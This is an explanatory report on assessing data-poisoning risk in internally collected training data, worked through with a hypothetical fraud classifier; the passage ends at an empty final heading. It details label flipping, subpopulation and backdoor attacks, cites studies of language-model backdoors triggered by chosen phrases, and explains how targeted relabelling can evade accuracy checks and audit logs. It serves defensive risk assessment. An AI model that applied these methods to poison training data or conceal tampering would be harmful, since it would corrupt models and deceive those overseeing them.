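# Assessing the risk of data poisoning in internally collected supervised training datasets

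## What data poisoning means for data collected in-house or from partners

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers built the first known attack of this kind in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. Text scraped from the open web is an obvious target because anyone can publish a page. An organisation that gathers its own records, or receives them from partners it knows, is sometimes right to conclude that poisoning is not a concern, but it is hard to tell when.

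### Supervised learning and an invented fraud classifier

Supervised learning trains a model on records that already have an answer attached, called a label. A record of a card payment might hold the amount, time, merchant and country, which are called features. The task is classification if the labels come from a fixed list of classes, and regression if they are numbers on a continuous scale. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If the record of a theft is labelled "legitimate", training on it makes the model more likely to call such payments legitimate.

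Developers usually divide their labelled records into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, then use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as the score above which a payment counts as suspicious. They keep the test set aside until the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new records. That estimate depends on the test labels being correct, so someone who can change labels in all three sets can damage the model and also falsify the estimate that would have revealed the damage.

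A hypothetical payment company trains a fraud classifier on 200,000 labelled transactions. Its own systems recorded 160,000 of them, and two partner banks supplied the other 40,000 under an agreement. 2,000 transactions (1%) are labelled "fraud" and the rest "legitimate". The company fears that somebody will relabel 100 of the fraud records as legitimate and change nothing else.

The poisoning rate, meaning poisoned records as a share of some stated set, is 0.05% if the set is the whole dataset and 5% if it is the fraud class. An assessment that quotes either figure without naming the set is close to useless. Plain accuracy is also a poor guide, because a model that classified every payment as legitimate would be right on 99% of these records and catch no fraud.

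### What counts as poisoning

In NIST's definition of data poisoning, the adversary "controls a subset of the training data by either inserting or modifying training samples". Deletion should also count, because an intruder who removes 100 fraud records deprives the algorithm of as many examples as one who relabels them, although the relabelled records also count as evidence for the wrong class. *Data Poisoning*, an online reference page, extends the term to data used for validation and testing. Tampering with that data is a reasonable worry, but the term usually covers only training data, and tampering with test labels is easier to think about as a way of hiding an attack.

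The company fears label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels but not the content of the records. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, contrasts this with feature-level poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and hides small distortions in quantities such as account balance or transaction frequency.

Data poisoning requires intent, so honest mistakes don't count, even though they can produce identical data. An analyst who misreads a complaint and clears a theft creates the same record as one who took a bribe to clear it, and the training algorithm treats the two alike. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary from their taxonomy. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from an open software-security community, likewise places false data that entered a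 training set by accident outside the scope of security, while acknowledging that the risk is real. The distinction matters when estimating risk because an attacker can pick the records that help most and work around the checks, whereas accidental errors are not targeted. It also means that finding 100 wrong labels is not enough to show that a company has been attacked.

Evasion manipulates the input to a finished model without changing the model or its training data. For example, a thief might split one large transfer into several ordinary-looking payments, hoping that the classifier will pass them. Older papers, such as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, call attacks on the training data causative and attacks that exploit the finished classifier exploratory. Nelson and colleagues drew the same distinction for spam, contrasting earlier attackers, who modified their emails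 to get past the filter, with new attacks that modified the filter by interfering with its training. A successful evasion can also become poisoning if the payment later enters the next training set with the label "legitimate".

In model poisoning, the adversary alters the model's parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues place most such attacks in federated learning and supply chains. In federated learning, many parties train local copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. In a supply chain, a supplier's component may carry malicious code. Someone with write access to the payment company's model file could poison the model without changing any transactions, so a clean dataset would not prevent the attack.

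### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to degrade the model's overall performance, perhaps until nobody can use it. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for specific inputs or a specific group of inputs and leaves the others mostly intact. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

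OWASP's guidance describes a trigger that would suit an attack on the payment company: the attacker trains the model to ignore one specific transaction amount, so a fraudulent transaction for that amount passes. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. Controlling the later input would be hard in many applications, but it is easy against a fraud classifier because the person committing the fraud usually chooses the amount.

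Sources define "targeted" differently. OWASP uses it as another name for backdoors and classes everything that affects regular inputs as "sabotage". Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, uses it for attacks that push errors into one particular class, and calls attacks that produce any kind of error "indiscriminate". Qiu notes that this distinction practically disappears in an experiment with two-class models. The same is true for the payment company, because every fraud that the model misses is an error towards "legitimate", whatever the attacker intended. NIST's definition, a change confined to chosen inputs, is more useful in this case.

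On that reading, the type of attack depends on which 100 records the attacker picks. Picking 100 thefts at random would make the model slightly worse at catching fraud in general, if it had any effect. Picking 100 thefts that all went through the same kind of merchant would be an attempt at targeted poisoning, and the company's overall fraud figures might still look normal afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues call this second pattern subpopulation poisoning, and report that researchers have carried it out by flipping labels on tabular data, the kind found in a transaction log.

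Not every attacker can set labels. In clean-label poisoning, every altered record has a label that a human reviewer would accept. Definitions vary, however. Vassilev and colleagues use the term when the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, while Qiu uses it when the labels look correct to human experts. Suppose a thief imitates a victim's spending so well that the company labels the payment legitimate. The label is false, but the attack meets the condition set by Vassilev and colleagues because the thief had no control over the label. A reviewer who sees only the transaction would accept the label, but one who phones the cardholder would not. Whether reviewing labels helps against such an attack therefore depends on what the reviewers can see.

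### Who recorded the data, and who produced it

"Internally collected" describes who recorded the data, not who produced the content or decided on the label. People find the phrase reassuring mostly because they confuse these roles.

The payment company's own systems wrote all 160,000 rows of its transaction log, and its engineers may be able to vouch for the database. But a person outside the company decided to make each payment and chose its amount, time and recipient, and some of those people were thieves. If the fraud labels are correct, most of what the classifier learns about fraud comes from records whose details criminals chose.

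The clearest documented case comes from email. Google records what happens inside Gmail, so its data are internally collected in the sense above. But outsiders write the messages, and users can report a message as "not spam", which feeds back into training. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from Google's side, describes advanced spammer groups that reported huge amounts of spam as not spam in order to shift the filter, with at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers did not need to break into Google's storage to do this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar episode at VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service came to misclassify that family. They also cite research on industrial plants, where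 detectors often retrain on readings from the plant's own sensors. An attacker who can imitate a corrupted sensor during training may keep the detector from catching a later attack.

| Data | Who records it | Who produces the content | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own transactions | The company | Its customers, and thieves | The company, perhaps relying on cardholders' complaints |
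| Partner data | The partner banks | The banks' customers, and thieves | The partner banks |
| Reports on Gmail messages | Google | Anyone who sends email | Users, in part |
| Files sent to a malware classifier | The service | Anyone who submits a file | Anti-virus signatures or other outside methods |

The payment company controls neither the recording nor the labelling of the 40,000 transactions from the two banks. An agreement with a reputable bank also does not change who made the payments.

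Banks have one advantage over email providers in defending against poisoning. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) observes that the financial institution assigns the labels itself, so a fraudster cannot directly mark a transaction as legitimate. But in the paper's simulations on two real bank datasets with synthetic frauds added, fraudsters could still poison the system's training set, because frauds that the system passed as legitimate entered it under that label.

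*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) notes that organisations usually keep their training sets confidential and well protected, but that retraining on data from live operation gives outsiders a way in. This fits the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list (Gmail, VirusTotal and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016), in which the attackers acted after the first release and counted on the system to keep learning. A fraudster has much less opportunity to poison a classifier that the company trains once, on old transactions, than one that it retrains every month.

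Some specialists doubt that outsiders can do much even then. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, argue that a fraud detector's training set is generally not available online. They add that production systems process so many transactions each day that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to inject enough to matter, so they focus on evasion attacks instead. One of the team works at Worldline, a large payments firm, which gives their judgement some weight. Vassilev and colleagues also say that poisoning attacks are difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

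The argument from volume is a good one for injected payments. A thief whose payments pass as legitimate adds them to a class that already holds 198,000 records, so 100 more amount to about 0.05% of it. Relabelling 100 fraud records as legitimate, however, removes 5% of a class of 2,000. It also requires access to labels, which a thief with a stolen card lacks but an employee or a partner bank may have. The doubts of Lunghi and colleagues therefore apply to outsiders who inject payments, and have little bearing on relabelling, the attack the company fears.

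### Likelihood, impact and residual risk

Disagreements of this kind are about likelihood, which has more than one official definition. NIST's online glossary defines it as the "chance of something happening", a wording from international standards, and also as a weighted, partly subjective judgement of the probability that a threat is *capable* of exploiting a weakness. The two definitions can give very different values. A database administrator may be capable of relabelling 100 records on any working day, while the chance that she will do so this year is tiny. For poisoning, the useful quantity is the estimated probability that an attack succeeds within a stated period. It has two parts, which FAIR Institute's *What Is Vulnerability?* quotes from NIST's guide to risk assessment: the likelihood that an adversary starts the attack, and the likelihood that the attack, once started, does harm.

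Impact is the harm that a successful attack would cause before the company finds and repairs it. *Appendix B* from ASPR (the US health department's office for emergency preparedness) reproduces the general definition in NIST's glossary, which is the magnitude of harm to expect from, among other things, unauthorised modification of information. With a poisoned model, the modification itself does almost no harm. The harm builds up afterwards with each payment for as long as the model stays in service, so the estimate should include time to discovery.

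NIST describes risk as a level of impact, given what a threat could do and how likely it is to occur. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. It is negligible if, under stated conditions, it is too small to warrant further treatment. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because, they say, it depends too heavily on the application, so the payment company will have to set its own.

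## How altered records change a trained model

A typical training algorithm measures the loss on a batch of records, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeats this many times. Each record pulls the model towards predicting its own label, whether or not that label is correct, and the trained model's score for a payment depends on how these pulls balance.

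Suppose the model can't distinguish between 200 of the payment company's training records, so it has to give them all the same score p, its estimated probability of fraud. If k of them are labelled "fraud", they contribute −k log p − (200 − k) log(1 − p) to the log loss, the usual loss for classification. This is smallest when p = k/200, so the algorithm does best by giving these payments a score equal to the share of them labelled "fraud".

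Suppose a merchant category has 150 fraud records and 50 legitimate payments that look just like them. With correct labels, the model scores these payments at 150/200, or 75%. If the attacker relabels 100 of the fraud records as legitimate, the score falls to 50/200, or 25%. A company that blocks every payment scoring above 50% would stop all such fraud before the attack and none of it afterwards. If the attacker had instead chosen 100 at random from all 2,000 fraud records, only seven or eight would have come from this category, and the score would have fallen to about 71%.

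Relabelling a share f of the thefts in a group lowers a score of p to (1 − f)p. If the relabelled thefts are picked at random, f is 5% in every group, and the only thefts that newly get through are those that would otherwise have scored between 50% and about 52.6%. If all 100 come from one category, f is two thirds in that category, and even a payment that would otherwise have scored 100% drops to 33%.

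This calculation makes assumptions that favor the attacker. A real model learns from all merchant categories together, and the 1,850 thefts in other categories may resemble these in amount, hour or country, which would make the model score these thefts higher than calculated here. The attack's success also depends on the blocking threshold, since a company that blocks everything above 20% would still stop a payment that scores 25%.

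### Poisoning as two nested optimisation problems

Researchers usually write poisoning as a bilevel optimisation, meaning one optimisation problem with another inside it. The attacker chooses the changes, and the defender then trains on the result. A general form is:

> Choose D′ from A(D, k) to minimise G(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D′, θ).

- D is the honest training set, and D′ is the training set after the attack.
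- k is the attacker's budget, the largest number of records that the attacker can change.
- A(D, k) is the set of all datasets that the attacker could make out of D with at most k changes of the permitted kind.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(D′, θ) is the training loss of a model with those parameters on the altered data.
- θ\* is the set of parameters that training produces.
- G is the attacker's own loss, which gets smaller as the model comes closer to doing what the attacker wants.

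Notation for the altered training set varies between papers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the clean set plus poisoned records, which describes injection but not relabelling or deletion. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker to replace records and defines the attacker's budget as a share of the training set.

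The choice of G determines the type of attack. If the attacker wants one particular input misclassified, G is the model's loss on that input paired with the wrong label. If the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall, the aim is to maximise the loss on clean validation data, as in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025). The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the same framework can also express backdoors. For a backdoor, G would measure the loss on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the attacker's chosen label.

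For the payment company, A(D, 100) contains every dataset produced by relabelling up to 100 of the 2,000 fraud records. The number of ways to pick exactly 100 has more than 170 digits. Because G depends on the data only through θ\*, the attacker has to work out what model a choice would produce before scoring it. This makes exact solutions infeasible except for simple models, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most published attacks as heuristics for the same two-level problem. One heuristic looks for altered records whose gradient (the direction in which they push the parameters) lines up with the gradient of the attacker's loss, so the defender's ordinary training steps also reduce the attacker's loss.

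An attacker doesn't need the best solution, though. In the calculation above, it was enough to pick 100 thefts from one merchant category, which takes no optimisation.

### Label flipping

Flipped labels move the decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model puts in different classes. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of dogs and parrots. When an attacker labels some dogs as parrots and some parrots as dogs, the boundary tilts and the model misclassifies more new pictures.

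Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how much mislabeled training images reduce accuracy. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), both with ten classes. They gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and left the test images unchanged. They trained three models on each version of the training data: two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

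The linear models lost the most accuracy. Logistic regression's accuracy on the digits fell from 90.05% to 87.65% with 5% of labels flipped and to 83.00% with 20% flipped. The linear SVM lost up to 6.6 percentage points on the clothing images. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points, and on the clothing images it lost less with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed throughout, so differences of half a point may be noise.

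The random forest's resistance to random label flips may not extend to targeted ones, which the experiment didn't include. When an attacker flips 20% of labels at random among ten classes, each wrong class receives only about 2% of the images from any true class. Four in five images still have the right label, so a model that follows the majority label among similar images will usually be right. An attacker can reverse that majority by giving the same wrong label to enough images in a small group of similar ones.

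The experiment also did not include rates as low as the payment company's. A rate of 5% of the whole dataset would mean 10,000 relabelled transactions, five times as many as the company has fraud records. Its classes were balanced, whereas fraud makes up 1% of the company's data.

### Targeted and subpopulation poisoning

A targeted attack changes the model's decision boundary near the chosen inputs and leaves most of the rest where it was. The closest published experiment to the payment company's case is in Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They defined a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure. They evaluated each attack by its target damage, which is the rise in the error rate on new inputs from the chosen subpopulation, and its collateral damage, which is the rise in the error rate on all other inputs.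 A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage.

Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add records but not alter existing ones. The attacker did not know which records the victim would train on, but had a separate dataset of the same kind. In the basic version, the attacker copied subgroup records, gave the copies the wrong label, and added them to the training data. Their poisoning rate is relative to the size of the subgroup, so a rate of 1 means one poisoned record for each record in the subgroup.

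One of the paper's datasets was UCI Adult, which is tabular, like a transaction log. It covers 48,843 people, and the task is to predict from demographic details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was a small neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. When the data was clustered into 100 subgroups, the worst-affected one had target damage of 33 points at a rate of 0.5, 38 points at a rate of 1, and 67 points at a rate of 2. The paper's text gives 48 poisoned records for the rate of 2, but its results table lists 48 as the size of the subgroup, so the number of poisoned records was probably nearer 100.

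Jagielski and colleagues also tried subgroups defined by education, race and gender, which is more like choosing a merchant category. The worst-affected subgroup had target damage of 47 points at a rate of 1 but only 25 points at a rate of 2. They attribute such reversals to the unpredictable behaviour of neural-network training. Each subgroup also had only 10 to 100 records, so a few test records could change the figure substantially.

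These results are for the most vulnerable subgroups, and the average is lower. Across the ten worst clusters in the census data, target damage at a rate of 1 averaged 24 points. On film reviews, where only the last layers of a language model were retrained, damage averaged under 4 points across ten sampled clusters, even at a rate of 2. No subgroup in any experiment fell to zero accuracy. An attacker willing to target any subgroup can exploit this variation, but one who wants to steal from a particular kind of merchant may find that category hard to poison.

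If the payment company's attacker relabels 100 of the 150 thefts in a category, there will be two mislabeled thefts for every correctly labeled one, which matches the highest ratio that Jagielski and colleagues tried. The comparison is rough, because they added records and the company's attacker changes existing ones, but it suggests that serious damage within the category is plausible.

Attack success also varies when the target is a single input. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 test images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to make a model misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images without changing their labels and repeated every attack eight times. On average, the attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time. But 58.67% of the 900 combinations of image and class succeeded every time, and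 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

They could predict much of this difference by training 100 clean models and recording how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. For images that the clean models often got wrong, poisoning succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For images that they nearly always got right, the average fell as low as 47.28% for certain target classes. By the same reasoning, a theft that the payment company's classifier barely catches today is probably an easier target than one it catches with confidence.

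### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker pairs a trigger with the label they want in the training data, so that the model learns a strong association between the two. Khan and Abusaqer tested this with the same images and classifiers, using a small white square as the trigger. They stamped it on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and labelled those images as class 0. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images and the attack success rate on test images from other classes with the square added.

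The figures below are for 20% of the training images poisoned.

| Images and classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
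| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

The backdoor was almost as reliable at the lower rates. Its lowest success rate in any condition was 96.67%, at the 5% rate on the clothing images. The random forest, which withstood random label flipping best, learned the backdoor perfectly in five of its six conditions.

Backdoors and random label flips affect a model so differently because of the clean records in the training set. A flipped label on an ordinary image conflicts with the correct labels on similar images, so the model can't fit it without getting some of them wrong. A backdoor's trigger appears in almost no clean images, so the model can give it a large weight with almost no increase in its loss on the clean data. Ordinary accuracy therefore hardly changes.

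A trigger in payment data could be an exact transaction amount, as in OWASP's example. An employee who can only change labels cannot put a chosen amount into past transactions, but can look for thefts that already share an uncommon feature and relabel those as legitimate. A backdoor made this way is nearly the same as a subpopulation attack, and its effect depends mainly on how many thefts with that feature are still labelled as theft.

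### Clean-label poisoning

Most experiments on clean-label poisoning use images, because an attacker can alter thousands of pixels slightly without making the label look wrong. In an attack called feature collision, the attacker alters an image of a parrot so that it still looks like a parrot to a person, but the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a particular image of a dog. Training the model to classify the altered image as a parrot then makes it likely to classify the dog image as a parrot too. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attack fails if training also updates the layers that produce the representations, because the representations of the two images then move apart.

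This dependence on training details turned out to be common. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers, then changed one thing at a time. In conditions close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time, with 100 trials each. When the training images were randomly flipped and cropped, a common practice called data augmentation, the success rate of the feature collision attack fell from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. The success rate of a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used a more modern network. Mirroring the target image reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7%.

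"Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?" compares six attacks on a common benchmark. In one test, the victim trained a model from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of which the attacker had altered. Five of the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. When the victim instead retrained only the last layer of an existing network on 2,500 images, the strongest attack succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker knew the exact network, and 8.5% of the time if the attacker did not.

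The 78.94% that Xu and colleagues reported comes from a recent re-test of Witches' Brew, also with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered. It does not overturn the 26%, because the settings differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three network designs, of which the attacker knew one. To measure the strongest possible threat, Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the training data, the design and the training method. Together, the two results suggest that what the attacker knows matters a great deal, and that neither percentage is much use as a general estimate.

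The 2021 findings offer little reassurance in the payment company's case, because the attacks that broke down relied on carefully computed changes to images, fitted to one network and often to one target. Relabelling thefts by merchant category doesn't require such changes. An attack still depends somewhat on the model when the attacker has to search for a vulnerable subgroup. Jagielski and colleagues found that target damage on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five worst clusters, dropped from about 62 points to about 16 when the attacker used a different network from the victim's to find the clusters. But an employee who already has a merchant category in mind can skip the search.

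Optimised clean-label attacks would also be harder to carry out on transactions than on images. Jagielski and colleagues note that tables with categorical features don't allow small continuous changes, which is why they tried their optimised attacks only on images. The clean-label threat to a fraud classifier is more likely to come from a thief who imitates a customer's normal spending.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

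Most of these experiments report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, but Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded in 2021 that percentage alone isn't enough to compare results from datasets of different sizes. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent pattern.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, argued in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. Their best-known result concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters,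 and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. In a second set of pretraining experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

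Souly and colleagues' experiments on supervised fine-tuning are more relevant to labelled datasets, because each training example pairs a request with the response that the model should give. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The figure of 250 comes from the pretraining experiments, so it isn't an estimate of the number needed for fine-tuning.

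Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors and didn't test small classifiers, so some of their explanations may not apply to such classifiers. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned examples by extra clean data. A fraud classifier usually stays about the same size as its dataset grows, so there may be nothing to offset the dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, but a random forest doesn't train in steps.

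The finding most likely to carry over is that when a trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, adding another million clean records does little to make a model of any size unlearn it. Khan and Abusaqer's results are consistent with this, since even simple linear models learned the trigger almost perfectly, but their smallest attack used about 400 of 8,000 images. Neither experiment shows how few poisoned records would be enough in a table of 200,000 transactions.

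Relabelled thefts are different because the dataset also contains correctly labelled thefts of the same kind, which counteract them. The useful percentage for this attack is therefore the share of similar records that the attacker controls. The company's 100 relabelled records are 0.05% of the dataset, 5% of the fraud class, and 67% of the 150 fraud records in the merchant category. The 67% figure, unlike the trivial-looking 0.05%, comes closest to predicting how the model will classify the next theft in that category.

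Jagielski and colleagues also studied an idealised learner that makes predictions for each subgroup using only that subgroup's records. They proved that, with high probability, an attack on such a learner needs fewer than twice as many records as the smallest subgroup is expected to contribute, however large the rest of the dataset is.

Collecting more data therefore protects against some attacks but not others. If the company doubled its dataset and the merchant category grew in proportion, it would contain 300 thefts and 100 legitimate payments that look like them. Relabelling 100 thefts would then lower the score from 75% to 50%, rather than to 25%. A backdoor with a trigger that never occurs in honest payments might still work just as well.

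Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Why overall test accuracy may barely move

Overall accuracy averages over all inputs, so damage to a small group almost disappears. If the group makes up a share w of all inputs, the fall in overall accuracy is

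> w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage.

The 150 thefts in the merchant category are 0.075% of the company's 200,000 records. Suppose the company tests its classifier on 20,000 new transactions with the same mix, including 200 thefts, 15 of them in this category. If the poisoned model misses all 15, and would otherwise have caught every one, accuracy falls by 15/20,000, or 0.075 percentage points. The standard error of accuracy on a test set of this size is about 0.05 percentage points for a model that is right 99.5% of the time. If the company draws a fresh test set each time it retrains, it could easily attribute a drop of that size to chance.

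The share of all frauds that the model catches is a better indicator, but not a decisive one. It would fall by 7.5 points, which someone might recognize as a problem or might attribute to thieves changing their methods. Within the affected merchant category, the share caught would fall from 100% to zero. The company would see this only if it measured results by category, and the measurement would be rough because it would rest on only 15 thefts.

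All this assumes that the attack changes little outside the category. In the census experiment, attacks at a rate of 1 on the five worst-affected subgroups raised error on everyone else by an average of 1.4 points. That increase is easy to overlook in a model with a clean accuracy of about 84%, but in a fraud classifier it would add 280 errors in 20,000 payments, which ought to be noticeable in the average error rate.

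Test accuracy can also mislead if the attacker relabels records before the company sets some aside for testing. In that case, about ten of the 15 thefts in the test set would be labeled "legitimate". A poisoned model that lets all 15 through would be scored as correct on about ten of them, while a sound model that catches all 15 would be scored as correct on only about five.

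## Where and by whom the data could be altered

Where an attacker gains access to the data limits what they can change and determines whether they can falsify the test labels as well as the training labels. It also affects whether anyone can identify them afterwards.

### The path of one record

One of the 150 thefts in the merchant category from the earlier calculation might be a phone bought with a stolen card. The thief chooses the shop, the amount and the hour. But Paladini and colleagues point out that a fraudster submits only a few raw attributes, while a bank's detector uses features that it calculates from the customer's history, such as how the payment compares with last month's spending. The thief can influence those features only indirectly. The log entry for the payment is accurate, so it shows no sign of tampering.

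The company's payment software writes the record, so anyone who can release a new version could make it skip certain payments or store the wrong merchant category. The new version would appear in the release history, and the stored payments would no longer match the money that moved, which the company has other reasons to check.

A scheduled job then copies the record to the database that the data scientists use. OWASP treats breaking into this transfer and breaking into the database as separate routes of attack. An intruder here could change, drop or add records. The originals in the payment system would still be correct, so as long as the company keeps them, comparing the two copies would expose the change.

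Administrators and some engineers can edit any field of any record in the database. The database can log the account and time of each edit, but only if someone has turned logging on. An administrator with enough rights may be able to edit the log too.

The record still needs a label. Suppose the company treats every payment as legitimate until a cardholder complains and a fraud analyst confirms the theft. An analyst can then mislabel a theft as legitimate just by rejecting the complaint or leaving the case open. This leaves a case file with a weak reason for how the analyst handled it. If the analyst confirmed the theft and later reversed the decision, the company would see the change only if its system keeps old labels instead of overwriting them.

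Next, the data engineers' scripts remove duplicates, discard broken records, translate the partner banks' codes into "fraud" and "legitimate", and merge everything into one file of 200,000 rows. One line in such a script could relabel 100 thefts, for instance by treating every dispute in one merchant category as a misunderstanding. This wouldn't change any source record, so the database's edit log would contain nothing unusual. An investigator could find the change in the script's history, if the engineers keep one, or by comparing the merged file with its sources. OWASP warns that classic supply-chain management may not fully cover work in notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists often run code piece by piece.

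Finally, the training program reads the file. Anyone who can change the program can make it skip some records, give them less weight or present them in a different order. *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a primer by two Ericsson engineers, counts reordering as data poisoning, alongside adding, deleting and changing data. OWASP instead classes manipulation of code and configuration as model poisoning. Changing the program leaves the stored file as it was, so an auditor who checked only the file would not detect the change.

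### Who could make the change

Fraud analysts, database administrators and data engineers need write access to do their jobs, so malicious changes they make look like routine work. An analyst who wanted to mislabel 100 thefts could do it over a year at about two a week, and each one might pass for a tired colleague's honest mistake. An administrator could relabel all 100 in a minute, but the new labels would disagree with the case files. Employees are also likely to know which merchant categories are worth targeting and whether anyone reads the logs.

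Contracted labellers can usually alter less of the data. If the company pays a contractor to review disputed payments, the contractor's staff see only the cases in their own queue and can write only the verdict. How much harm one of them could do depends on how the contractor divides the work. A labeller who receives a random tenth of the cases would see about 15 of the 150 thefts in the category. Calling all 15 legitimate would lower the model's score from 75% to 67.5%, still well above the 50% at which the company blocks payments. But if the contractor sorts cases by merchant type, perhaps because people work faster on one kind of case, the same labeller may see all 150. The company might not be able to tell which labeller was responsible, because some contractors may return all their verdicts under one shared account.

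An outsider who steals an account gets the same rights as its owner, so an analyst's stolen account is far less dangerous than an administrator's. The log would record every change under the owner's name, so an investigator would probably suspect the owner first. The timing of the changes might reveal the intruder, and OWASP gives changes to data outside office hours as an example of suspicious manipulation. Outsiders start with less knowledge than employees, but an account that can write to a table can usually read it too, and the table contains the merchant categories.

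Compromised software could alter the data without anyone logging in. Data-processing libraries and feature-engineering tools run inside the development environment, where, as OWASP notes, a malicious component could access the training data. If it changed labels in memory, between reading one file and writing the next, the database would have no edit to log. To find the change, the company would have to know which version of which component ran that day, then rerun the job with a clean one. An attacker who tampered with a general-purpose library probably wouldn't know what the company's merchant codes mean, so targeting a chosen category would require a component built for this company. A cruder attack, such as relabelling some examples of the rarer class, wouldn't require that knowledge.

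The largest group of potential attackers is the people whose behaviour the company records, and they have the weakest access. They can add records but can't edit old ones. Thieves can't choose their labels either. Cardholders have some influence, because an analyst who believes a false complaint about a real purchase may label a legitimate payment "fraud". Isaac and Reno observe that a few malicious values need not spoil the training when feedback comes from many sources, but an attacker who compromises the feedback flow itself can inject anything. One lying cardholder would do little harm, but an intruder in the system that carries every complaint to the analysts could suppress all the complaints about one kind of merchant.

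### Retraining on live data

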